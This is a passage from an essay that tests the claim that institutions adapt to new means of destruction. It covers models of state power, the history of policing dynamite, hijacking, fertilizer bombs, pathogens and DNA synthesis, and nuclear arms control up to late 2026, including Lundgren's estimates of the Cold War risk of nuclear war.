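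The response time, or how long institutions take to establish effective control once people recognize a danger, is hard to estimate from these data. The researchers sampled societies once a century, so they could hardly detect a shorter delay. In the 2021 study, Turchin and colleagues describe innovations as spreading "relatively rapidly" within a connected region when they spread "on the time scale of centuries".

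The dates of the first very large empires suggest delays of a similar length. Assyrian reliefs show mounted archers in the ninth century BCE. Cyrus founded the Persian Empire about three centuries later, around 550 BCE, and the Han dynasty began in China in 202 BCE, more than six centuries after the reliefs.

But these gaps include the time cavalry took to arrive. The Chinese state of Zhao adopted mounted archery in 307 BCE, and its rival Qin unified China less than a century later, in 221 BCE. Qin's success had many other causes, including its harsh and efficient administration, so the example does not establish a response time. But it suggests that a threatened government could sometimes adapt much faster than the spread of technology across a continent would indicate.

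Modern communications have removed most of the time that institutions and weapons once took to spread. Distant societies used to have generations to hear about a new weapon before they faced it. A weapon that consists mainly of information, such as a recipe for a pathogen, could now reach them within days.

Technology itself probably changes faster too. Turchin and colleagues discuss an older model in which

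dT/dt = kNT,

where T is the level of technology, N is world population and k is a constant. Technology's percentage growth rate is then proportional to population. The world has roughly eighty times as many people as in 500 BCE, so if k has not changed, a century of delay today allows as much technological change as 8,000 years did then. Nobody should trust that figure, but it shows why institutions could respond faster than ancient ones and still fall further behind.

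### A threshold where correction stops

Institutions might also correct themselves for most of history and then lose the ability. Hunter illustrates this with a plastic ruler in *The Buckling World Hypothesis*. If you push gently on both ends, the ruler springs back to straight when something disturbs it. Past a certain force, the straight position becomes unstable and the ruler buckles up or down.

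Hunter replaces the force with technological progress and the curvature with state power, defined as a state's capacity to prevent and mitigate threats to its security. With modest technology, a tyrant cannot watch everyone and eventually faces a revolt, while rebels lack the means to weaken the state permanently. State power therefore returns to a semi-anarchic middle level. Once technology passes some threshold, individuals can threaten the state continually. The state may respond with surveillance so effective that revolt becomes hopeless, or it may collapse, and the dangerous technology left behind would make order very hard to restore.

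When a reader questioned the comparison, Hunter replied that the ruler was an informal way of introducing a pitchfork bifurcation. The standard equation for one is

dx/dt = μx − x³,

where x would be the distance of state power from its middle level and μ the amount by which technology exceeds the threshold. Below the threshold μ is negative, so any deviation shrinks. Above it, a small deviation grows until x reaches √μ or −√μ, which correspond to tyranny and anarchy.

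Recovery also slows as the system nears the threshold. A small deviation shrinks by nearly two thirds in a time of about 1/|μ|, so recovery takes ten times as long when μ is −0.1 as when it is −1. If the model is right, a long history of recoveries does not show that the system will recover next time, though increasingly slow recoveries would be a warning.

Hunter does not argue that the threshold exists, and concedes that the model neglects people's capacity to develop protective technology. The sharp split also depends on an exact balance between the pulls toward tyranny and anarchy. If we add even a small constant push toward state control, the middle level moves gradually toward tyranny as technology advances, rather than splitting suddenly. Bostrom's observation that surveillance keeps getting easier makes this unbalanced version at least as plausible. Institutions do adapt in it, but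 toward a tyranny that most people would want to avoid.

### Adaptation by elimination

The most serious difficulty with projecting past adaptation forward is how it happened. Turchin and colleagues write that the key mechanism in the 2013 simulation is "the elimination of groups and societies" that fail to acquire or keep ultrasocial institutions. Tilly counted about five hundred more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. The survivors had adapted impressively, but a political unit chosen at random in 1500 had at most about a one-in-twenty chance of being among them.

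Suppose a hundred separate societies encounter a new weapon, and each has a 20 per cent chance of developing the institutions it needs. At least one is almost certain to succeed. If the successful societies then conquer the rest, later historians will find strong institutions everywhere and may conclude that societies adapt to new weapons. But a single global civilization with the same 20 per cent chance of success would have an 80 per cent chance of failing.

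Elimination often left conquered people alive under new rulers, whose institutions they adopted. But this required a conqueror who had escaped the failure. If a pathogen or a nuclear war devastated the whole world, no better-governed neighbor would be left to take over.

Wendt distinguishes selection among many organisms from the development of one, and he treats the international system as a single organism, like an embryo developing into an adult. The comparison gives his argument little support. Embryos develop reliably because selection over many generations removed lineages that developed badly, but the international system has no ancestors. Wendt also relies on selection to explain the move to collective security, arguing that states which help one another are more likely to survive and will eventually "colonize the system".

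The growth of states has not ended anarchy among them, either. *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) finds that the largest polity has grown from hundreds of people to billions over the last 12,000 years. Yet the largest states still recognize no government above them. Wendt thinks it implausible that consolidation would stop with two states balancing each other forever, but a safe first strike requires only two states and a single failure of the balance between them.

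These theories also disagree about whether a world state would last. In the Turchin model, larger polities are more likely to break up, but ultrasocial traits hold them together. A state without rivals would gradually lose those traits and then probably disintegrate. Wendt expects the memory of anarchy to help hold a world state together, as the memory of Nazism helps define modern Germany.

Defenders of co-evolution can answer that societies also learn from other people's disasters. When a weapon gave one state an advantage, its neighbors often copied it before anyone conquered them, and governments can copy institutions too. Wendt argues that memories of the world wars encouraged European integration, and suggests that a regional nuclear war might similarly encourage global integration. This is a good answer for dangers that cause limited harm at first, but not for a danger that causes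 a global catastrophe the first time it appears.

They can also argue that real governments have foresight. Societies in the simulation acquire institutions by chance, while real governments can design them deliberately, as they did with nuclear arms control. The simulation's success shows that the broad pattern of empires can be explained without foresight, not that premodern rulers lacked it. Foresight is the better answer to the problem of elimination, because it does not require anyone to fail first. But relying on it means giving up the claim that more destructive weapons produce stronger government by themselves, since people would have to see the danger and choose to act.

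Policing may need less foresight, because almost two hundred governments can try different ways of controlling explosives or pathogens and copy whatever works without having to conquer one another. This can be enough only if failures stay local while governments learn.

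## Did policing adapt when individuals gained new means of destruction?

Dynamite, passenger jets, explosive fertilizer, laboratory pathogens and made-to-order DNA gave small groups new ways to do harm, or at least made governments fear they would. They are the closest real cases to Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, although none let a few people devastate civilization. Governments responded in every case, but the strength of the adaptation objection depends on how long they took, how much harm attackers did in the meantime and whether the controls lasted.

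### Dynamite and the anarchists

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. It was much more powerful than gunpowder, safe enough to carry in a bag and widely sold to mines and quarries. Britain had licensed explosives factories and stores since 1875, mainly to prevent industrial accidents, but licensing did not stop the Fenians, Irish republicans who began bombing British targets in 1881. In April 1883, days after police found a secret nitroglycerin factory in Birmingham, Parliament passed the Explosive Substances Act, which required anyone caught with explosives in suspicious circumstances to prove a lawful purpose.

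London's police also set up the Special Branch, a political detective force, in 1883. The historian Richard Bach Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, argues that the new force and the explosives law helped Britain cope with anarchists a decade later. They did not immediately stop the Fenians, whose campaign continued until 1885. Jensen notes in *Anarchist terrorism and global diasporas, 1878–1914* that a bombing on the London Underground injured 70 people in 1883.

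Anarchists took up bombing across Europe and the Americas. Jensen calculates that between 1880 and 1914 they killed at least 160 people outside Russia and injured about 500, using guns and daggers as well as bombs. That is fewer than five deaths a year, but the dead included presidents, prime ministers and monarchs. One historian estimates that anarchists killed at least 2,000 people in Russia in 1906 and 1907, after the revolution of 1905 had temporarily broken the central government's authority. Russian anarchists had no better explosives than anarchists elsewhere, which suggests that the strength of the state explains much of the difference.

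After an Italian anarchist murdered Empress Elisabeth of Austria in Switzerland, European governments met in Rome in late 1898 for the first international conference on terrorism. Governments ignored some of its formal recommendations. Its most useful result was an unwritten agreement to exchange more information, which police officials reached in two secret meetings. Sir Howard Vincent, the British delegate who had arranged those meetings, claimed that the conference prevented anarchist attacks for a year and a half, but he was not a neutral judge.

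The assassinations of King Umberto of Italy in 1900 and President McKinley in 1901 led to larger changes. Italy had kept one policeman abroad to coordinate its spying on anarchists, but within a few years it had officers in New York, Buenos Aires, London and Egypt. The US Secret Service began guarding the president full time in 1902. Ten governments signed a secret agreement in St. Petersburg in 1904 on expelling anarchists and sharing information about them. Italy, France, Britain and the United States stayed out. The United States did so partly because it had no national police system that could cooperate with the Europeans. By early 1914 Switzerland, Sweden, Norway and Portugal were insisting that some police messages go through diplomats, which slowed the messages, and the First World War then ended the arrangement as a general alliance.

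Jensen credits good intelligence with preventing some attacks. In 1906, for example, Italian police found three bombs near a railway line that the king was about to use. But Jensen doesn't think policing was the main reason for the decline in anarchist violence in most of Europe. In Italy and France, legal unions and growing socialist parties gave discontented workers another outlet, and the Italian government worked to deny anarchists publicity. Spain relied on harsh repression, and anarchist violence continued there.

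The police sometimes made matters worse. In 1902 a dismissed informer used money from an Italian police officer to buy a revolver and travel to Brussels, where he shot at the king of Belgium. Cases like this, and the revenge attacks that followed crackdowns, support Ćirković's worry that stronger control can create more attackers.

Changing people's motives therefore did more against dynamite attacks than Bostrom expects it to do against a Type-1 danger. Fewer attackers meant fewer deaths, so a government did not have to stop every attacker.

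### Hijacking

The American response to hijacking was much more successful, at least for a time. The first hijacking of a US airliner took place in May 1961, and Congress made air piracy a federal crime that September. Hijackings became common from 1968. Most early hijackers wanted to go to Cuba, while later ones often demanded ransoms. By the end of 1972 hijackers had seized well over a hundred American aircraft, though they had killed few people.

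Airlines resisted searching everyone because they feared the cost and thought passengers would object. From 1969, some airlines used a behavioral profile to pick out suspicious passengers and checked only them for weapons. In November 1972, three hijackers threatened to crash a Southern Airways jet into the nuclear complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Less than a month later, the government ordered airlines to screen every passenger and search all carry-on bags starting January 5, 1973.

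Hijackings of American aircraft fell from roughly thirty in 1972 to one or two in 1973. Universal passenger screening was only part of the reason, because Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to prosecute hijackers or send them back. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961–1976* (Landes, 1978) estimated that there would have been between 41 and 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 without universal screening and the increased chance of arrest.

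On September 11, 2001, nineteen men got through these checkpoints with short knives and killed nearly 3,000 people. Airport staff were looking mainly for guns and bombs, and airlines had trained crews to cooperate with hijackers, assuming that hijackers wanted to land somewhere. The controls of 1973 had worked well against the familiar kind of hijacking, but the threat to Oak Ridge had shown in 1972 that a hijacker could use the aircraft itself as a weapon. After the attacks, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors under new federal rules.

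### Explosive fertilizer

Mining companies began using ammonium nitrate fertilizer as a cheap explosive in the 1950s. Antiwar radicals killed a researcher with a fertilizer bomb at the University of Wisconsin in 1970. That year Congress required explosives dealers to hold federal licenses, but farmers could still buy the fertilizer freely. In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh used a truckload of it to destroy a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people.

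In 1996 Congress responded to the Oklahoma City bombing by ordering a study of possible controls. Binding federal rules for high-risk chemical sites came only in 2007, and owed more to the attacks of 2001 than to the bombing. These rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), required sites to report dangerous chemicals, write security plans and accept inspections. Congress also told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate. The department proposed rules in 2011 but had not completed them by 2023.

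Even the program for chemical sites had gaps. In 2013 a fire at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people. The company had not told the department about its ammonium nitrate, although the rules required it to.

CFATS lapsed on July 28, 2023, because Congress had authorized it only for a fixed term. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the program (Congressional Research Service, 2023, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*). Senator Rand Paul alone objected to a quick vote in the Senate, which soon went into recess.

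The chemical industry had not campaigned for the standards to expire. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* quotes two trade associations that wanted them renewed, one of which cited official figures that put the increase in sites' security measures at almost 60 per cent. The rules had covered about 3,300 high-risk sites. In Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023), the director of CISA, the responsible agency, warned that the risk was growing every day.

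Members of Congress later tried to revive the program. According to 3E, a chemical-compliance company, one attempt was to attach it to the annual defense bill. In September 2025, more than two years after the lapse, CISA's notice *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* still said that the agency could not inspect companies or enforce their security plans. By contrast, the European Union has barred shops since 2021 from selling fertilizer rich in ammonium nitrate to members of the public who have no license.

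### Access to pathogens

In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. The United States did not restrict shipments of dangerous microbes until 1997, after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail with no good reason to have them. The new restrictions did not require laboratories to tell the government which dangerous microbes they already held.

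In the fall of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people and making seventeen others ill. Congress responded with a law, enacted in June 2002, that required every laboratory with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, to register. It also required the FBI to check people before they could handle these agents. The rules took effect in early 2003.

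The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If the FBI is right, rules to keep outsiders away from pathogens would not have stopped him. In 2012 the government added continuing checks on the reliability of people who work with the most dangerous agents. No similar attack has followed in the United States, but such attacks were so rare before the rules existed that two decades without one are little evidence of how well the rules work.

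### Screening orders for DNA

Controls on stored pathogens are less useful if people can build a pathogen from DNA ordered from a company. Scientists in New York made this point in 2002, when they published their construction of a poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that some companies were already voluntarily checking orders against lists of dangerous sequences. It also reports that in 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, but did not require companies to screen orders.

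As with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, scientists and companies acted before anyone had done harm. A federal advisory board recommended in December 2006 that the government set mandatory screening standards and fund only researchers who bought from compliant companies. Officials instead published voluntary guidance in 2010, reasoning that they could update it easily and would not need a new regulator.

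The government first adopted the board's funding condition in April 2024. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives April 26, 2025 as the planned start of the condition's first stage. Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the condition within 90 days. They published the replacement on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late.

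*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the new policy's requirements. Researchers with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check their customers and use government-tested software to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA). Violators can lose their funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, nearly 21 years after the advisory board's recommendation.

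It still does not cover privately funded buyers, who carry out an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January to regulate the whole market. The House has a similar bill, but Congress had passed neither by mid-November.

Most other countries have weaker rules or none. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that Britain relies on voluntary guidance, the European Union expects to adopt a binding law in 2027, New Zealand's bill has stalled, and China and India have no national policy. Some large Chinese suppliers say they screen orders to an industry standard anyway. Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules could reach about half of global orders because foreign companies want American customers.

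They also count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. This increase overstates how much policy adapted, because most of the 18 were bills, letters, strategies and reports. Only the April 2024 framework set a condition on what researchers could buy.

Even campaigners' goals for 2030 fall well short of Bostrom's standard for effective policing. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those caught a given order, a supplier chosen at random would have a 72 per cent chance of catching it. If someone placed the order with five suppliers, at least one would probably fill it (81 per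 cent), but at least one would almost certainly flag it (over 99 per cent). Screening at that level would detect attempted purchases more reliably than it would prevent them, and its value would depend on how quickly the police acted on a report.

Bostrom himself recommends measures of this kind. He suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting laboratories own synthesis machines. The new American policy lets laboratories keep their machines but requires each machine to run only jobs that approved software has authorized. Bostrom says such steps give only partial protection, against a limited set of dangers.

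### Are individuals becoming more destructive?

All this assumes that small groups have been gaining destructive power. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson doubts this because he had seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes. He cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone could have 200 or 2,000 years earlier.

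Some of the worst recent attacks fit Kelly's claim well. An arsonist with gasoline killed 192 people on a South Korean subway train in 2003, and people have always been able to set fire to crowded buildings. Jensen also observes that the dagger and the pistol often served anarchists better than dynamite did. But in 2015 a pilot killed 149 other people by flying an airliner into a mountain, which nobody could have done in 1815. Kelly might answer that the pilot was not working alone, since thousands of people built and maintained the aircraft. That would keep the claim true but make it less relevant, because an attacker only needs access to what other people have made.

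Sandberg plotted a lethality index that the military historian Trevor Dupuy devised, on which nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle offer about the same lethality per dollar. Sandberg added that heavier weapons need large support teams. A Type-1 danger depends on the least money, skill and help that a group needs to do enormous damage, so lethality per dollar is the wrong measure. Someone with a thousand dollars can buy a rifle but cannot buy a tiny fraction of a hydrogen bomb. One reader of Hanson's post also pointed out that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build.

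Deaths in actual attacks do not settle the question either, because a handful of extreme events cannot establish a trend up or down. The Wall Street bombing of 1920, probably the work of one anarchist with a wagonload of dynamite, killed 33 people by Jensen's count. Oklahoma City killed 168, and the attacks of 2001 killed about 157 people for each hijacker. Since Hanson wrote, well-known attacks by lone individuals have been less deadly, including a shooting in Christchurch in 2019 (51 dead), an arson attack in Kyoto the same year (36) and a car attack in Zhuhai in 2024 (35). The attacks up to 2001 show a steep rise in deaths, but the later ones suggest no rise.

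Death tolls depend on how many people want to kill and how well the police stop them, as well as on destructive power. If technology made individuals more dangerous and policing improved at the same pace, deaths would stay flat. Hanson would therefore expect a flat death toll if the danger had not grown, and a believer in institutional adaptation would expect one even if it had.

Hanson's doubt is a good answer to people who say that the world is visibly becoming more vulnerable. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom, who does not claim this. His hypothesis requires only one sufficiently bad invention, and in the easy nukes scenario no rising trend would have given a warning.

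### How long control took

The dates below for dynamite are British, and the rest are American. Control counts as effective once attacks of that kind became rare, plausibly in part because of the new measures.

| Means | Available | First serious incident | First legal control | Control effective | Harm before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | 1867 | 1881 | 1875 (trade), 1883 (suspicious possession) | About 1885 | A few deaths, at least 70 injuries |
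| Hijacking | By the 1930s | 1961 | 1961 (criminal law) | 1973, until 2001 | Well over 100 hijackings, few deaths |
| Fertilizer bombs | 1950s | 1970 | 2007 | Doubtful; site rules lapsed in 2023 | At least 169 deaths |
| Laboratory pathogens | Before 1984 | 1984 | 1997 (shipment), 2003 (possession) | Uncertain | 5 deaths, nearly 770 other illnesses |
| Synthetic DNA | 2002 | None known | 2004 (smallpox virus only) | Not yet | None known |

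Policing did adapt, which shows that governance is not fixed. It adapted without a High-tech Panopticon. Britain got through the Fenian campaign with a new law and a small detective force, and metal detectors at airports ended a wave of hijackings. These modest measures support Bostrom's critics because none of them took a country out of the semi-anarchic default condition.

These controls were enough because the attackers who got through could do only limited damage. American authorities introduced universal screening after more than a hundred hijackings. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths, so a society that needs a hundred incidents to gain control stays below it only if each incident kills fewer than 12 million people on average. If one incident could kill billions, even the fastest of these responses would have come too late, because every effective control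 followed at least one attack.

A critic may reply that governments were slow because the harm was small, and would move faster against something worse. Hijacking partly supports this, since officials tolerated years of detours to Cuba but ordered universal screening within weeks of the threat to Oak Ridge. The Oklahoma City bombing does not support it, since it was the deadliest terrorist attack the United States had suffered, and twelve years passed before any federal rule restricted how companies stored the bomb's main ingredient.

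The speed of control seems to have depended partly on how easily the authorities could reach the people involved. Every airline passenger has to pass through an airport, and one regulator could give orders to all the airlines. Fertilizer is sold by thousands of farm suppliers, and nearly all the buyers are innocent. DNA synthesis is more like air travel, with a limited number of companies, many of which want regulation, yet binding rules have taken more than two decades. It has had no incident comparable to the 1972 hijacking in which the hijackers threatened to crash an airliner into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge. In these few cases, fast control required both a frightening incident and a convenient place to impose it, and there may be neither for a dangerous new technology.

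The lapses are a separate problem for the idea that governance rises with danger. By August 2023 the government had lost its power to inspect the sites that stored ammonium nitrate, although the chemical was as explosive as before. The DNA policy could also lapse, because a future president can revise it and the agency that sets its standards depends on yearly funding. If a danger is permanent, the controls have to be permanent too. If a control has a 2 per cent chance of lapsing in any given year, the chance that it lapses at least once in fifty years is 64 per cent. A country can survive a lapse in its fertilizer rules and restore them later, but a single lapse in the controls on a pathogen that could kill billions might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

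## Was nuclear danger brought under control in time?

A large nuclear war might pass Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which no terrorist attack has come close to, and governments have known since August 1945 that one bomb can destroy a city. Both sides therefore cite the nuclear record. Critics of the hypothesis can say that states have signed treaties and set up inspections to limit nuclear weapons, and have not used one in war since Nagasaki. Bostrom answers that the superpowers fully acknowledged the danger, yet lived with it for decades and disarmed only a little.

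### Eight decades of controls

The most ambitious proposal came almost at once. On June 14, 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch asked the United Nations to create an authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Baruch warned of "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*).

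The United States offered to give up its bombs, but only once the authority was working. Soviet diplomats wanted a ban first and controls later. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained and could still block it in the Security Council. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949.

If control had to be in place before a second country had the bomb, the world had four years to establish it. An authority like the one Baruch proposed would have moved the world partway out of the semi-anarchic default condition, at least for this technology. Bostrom notes that most of the scientists who had built the bomb favored such proposals, but by then they had little say in policy.

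Governments settled for smaller measures. The dates below show when each came into operation.

| Year | Measure | What it did | Years after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspects civilian nuclear sites for diversion to weapons | 12 |
| 1963 | Hotline and Partial Test Ban Treaty | Linked Washington and Moscow directly; moved test explosions underground | 18 |
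| 1970 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Most states renounced the bomb; five nuclear states promised to pursue disarmament | 25 |
| 1972 | SALT I and Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers; limited missile defenses | 27 |
| 1988 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles | 43 |
| 1994 | START I | Made deep cuts in long-range weapons | 49 |
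| 2011 | New START | Capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads | 66 |

Several advances in controlling nuclear danger followed a scare. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive, and within a year the two governments set up a hotline. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and exporting countries then agreed on common rules for nuclear sales. In 1991 inspectors in Iraq uncovered a weapons program that the IAEA had missed. By 1997 the agency had drawn up stricter inspections for countries willing to accept them. This is co-evolution much as the critics describe it, because each failure exposed a gap and governments closed part of it without creating a world government.

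The arsenals nevertheless grew for four decades after Hiroshima, peaking at about 70,000 warheads worldwide in 1986. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both superpowers kept fitting several warheads to each missile. By 2025 the world total had fallen to roughly 12,000. Treaties organized and verified much of that reduction, but Mikhail Gorbachev's change of policy and the collapse of the Soviet Union probably contributed more to it than any gradual strengthening of institutions. The remaining warheads may still be enough to devastate civilization.

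### The treaties in late 2026

Governments have abandoned much of this structure. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. It withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and the treaty ended. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last remaining treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, which expired on February 5, 2026.

President Trump did not try to negotiate a successor to New START and turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits in the meantime, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). But China has long resisted formal talks, arguing that its arsenal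 is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

Nothing has replaced the treaty. On November 19, 2026, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and made no commitment to reduce their arsenals (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). They also affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement that *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces to Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the meeting could be a starting point but that there were no grounds for expecting negotiations soon (Sputnik, *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启*, 2026).

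The NPT is in better shape legally than politically. Its members meet every five years or so to review it, and the 2026 conference ended in New York on May 22 without an agreed document. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) reports that this was the third failure in a row since the last success in 2010. The main cause was a paragraph on Iran's failure to meet its obligations, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on improving the review process. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", as the Arms Control Association reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

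Viet may be right about the treaty's credibility, but countries remain bound by the treaty when a conference fails. The treaty still has 191 parties, and no new nuclear state appeared after the conferences failed in 2015 and 2022. The end of New START is a clearer loss because it removed legal limits on the weapons themselves. Like the American rules on explosive fertilizer, nuclear controls can lapse while the danger they address persists.

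### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that he could imagine fifteen to twenty-five countries having the bomb in the 1970s. Today nine have it. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group or other non-state actor has ever had a nuclear weapon. Bostrom himself partly credits treaties and other nonproliferation efforts, and Bandarra (2026) also judges in *No Consensus, Again* that the NPT was central to preventing the spread of the bomb.

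This success is the best historical evidence that modest institutions can contain a very destructive technology. Physics made it much easier, though, because the material for a bomb comes from large plants that inspectors and spy satellites can look for. Like airports, these plants are a convenient place to impose control. The success therefore suggests that institutions could contain another technology with a similar bottleneck, but not that they could contain easy nukes.

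Bostrom emphasizes the arsenals of the countries that already had the bomb. Both superpowers accepted that an accident or a crisis could destroy them at any time. He argues that they could have greatly reduced the risk, and saved more than ten trillion dollars, by giving up most of their warheads. Decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament, which he treats as a failure to solve the "most obvious collective action problem" in the world.

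The two readings are compatible. Preventing the spread of the bomb mostly meant strong states restraining weaker ones, which both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted. To reduce their own arsenals, they had to restrain themselves while each feared the other. Success at nonproliferation is therefore poor evidence that great powers could jointly give up a weapon they valued, as Bostrom's "safe first strike" would require.

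A defender of existing institutions can object that Bostrom makes disarmament sound too easy. Leaders kept their warheads partly because they believed fear of nuclear war was preventing another world war. If they were right, keeping the weapons might have been a reasonable choice rather than a failure to adapt. But in that case the safety came from deterrence, which also depended on a favorable technical fact.

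By the mid-1960s both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, most importantly missiles on submarines, so neither could expect to win by shooting first. Before then, Bostrom notes, American war plans had leaned much further toward a preemptive strike in a crisis. The submarines may have been less well hidden than leaders supposed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period when the Navy knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Better sensors and data processing could now make hidden weapons easier to find again, especially those of states with small arsenals, and the safety they provide could disappear even if every treaty stayed in force.

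### How much was luck?

Whether nuclear danger was brought under control in time depends partly on how likely nuclear war was before controls were in place. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated this with Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1 per cent. Lundgren averages the midpoint of Kennedy's range with Bundy's figure to get 21.3 per cent.

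Lundgren assumes that war would have begun only after a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that half of such provocations would have led to nuclear war. The starting chance of a provocation is therefore about 43 per cent, twice the starting chance of nuclear war. He gives this guess very little weight, as if it came from 1.172 earlier crises of which 0.5 had involved a provocation. Adding one real crisis without a provocation lowers the ratio to 0.5 in 2.172, or 23 per cent. Half of that, 11.5 per cent, is his revised chance that the Cuban crisis would end in nuclear war.

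Lundgren then supposes that all the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as Cuba. Since they also passed without a nuclear war, the estimate for each falls further, and the chance that any of them would have caused a nuclear war is 14.3 per cent.

Lundgren also counts accidents and false alarms, such as the one in 1979, when a training tape made American computers show a massive Soviet attack. He weights each incident by how easily leaders could have mistaken it for a real attack and how likely they would then have been to retaliate. He estimates a 34.9 per cent chance that some mishap would have started a nuclear war during the Cold War. With crises included, the chance rises to 44.3 per cent over 44 years, or about 1.3 per cent a year. At that rate, each decade without better control carried a 12 per cent chance of nuclear war.

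Bostrom cites Lundgren as estimating that the superpowers had a less than 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. Based on the figures for crises and mishaps alone, that chance was nearly 56 per cent. Lundgren's estimate falls below 50 per cent when he adds the danger that a large conventional war would turn nuclear and covers a period of 66 years.

One incident in 1983 raises Lundgren's estimate considerably. On September 26 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence and the procedures required him to report an attack. Sunlight had set off the satellite warning. Lundgren counts this as the one known case in which the Soviet command system mistook a mishap for an attack, even though Petrov did not report one. Without the incident, Lundgren's estimate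 of the chance of war from mishaps falls from 34.9 to 14.6 per cent, and the combined figure for the Cold War drops to about 27 per cent.

The Petrov incident of 1983 poses a problem for the argument from institutional adaptation, because the hotline, the test-ban treaty, the NPT and SALT I were all in place by then. On Lundgren's reading, the danger came from an official warning system, and an officer averted it by disregarding that system's rules.

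The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the chance of nuclear war had always been very low. Waltz thought the bomb itself kept it low, because leaders who know that a war could destroy their country behave cautiously. Mueller argued that after two world wars the major powers did not want a third, with or without nuclear weapons. Neither explanation gives much credit to treaties, but Waltz's supports a broad form of the adaptation objection, in which governments change their behavior because a weapon frightens them. It also implies that the world survived within the semi-anarchic default condition through mutual fear.

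This is hard to settle with statistics. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* accepts that Bayesian methods can help people revise their own guesses, but objects that nobody can adjudicate between one person's guess and another's. This objection applies to Lundgren's calculation, which relies on an average of Kennedy's and Bundy's opinions. However, Hellman, who applies methods from engineering risk analysis to deterrence, points out that even very crude estimates can be useful. If deterrence fails once in a hundred million years, nobody needs to worry. If it has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, a child born today is more likely than not to live to see a nuclear war. The danger would be negligible only if Lundgren's figure were hundreds or thousands of times too high.

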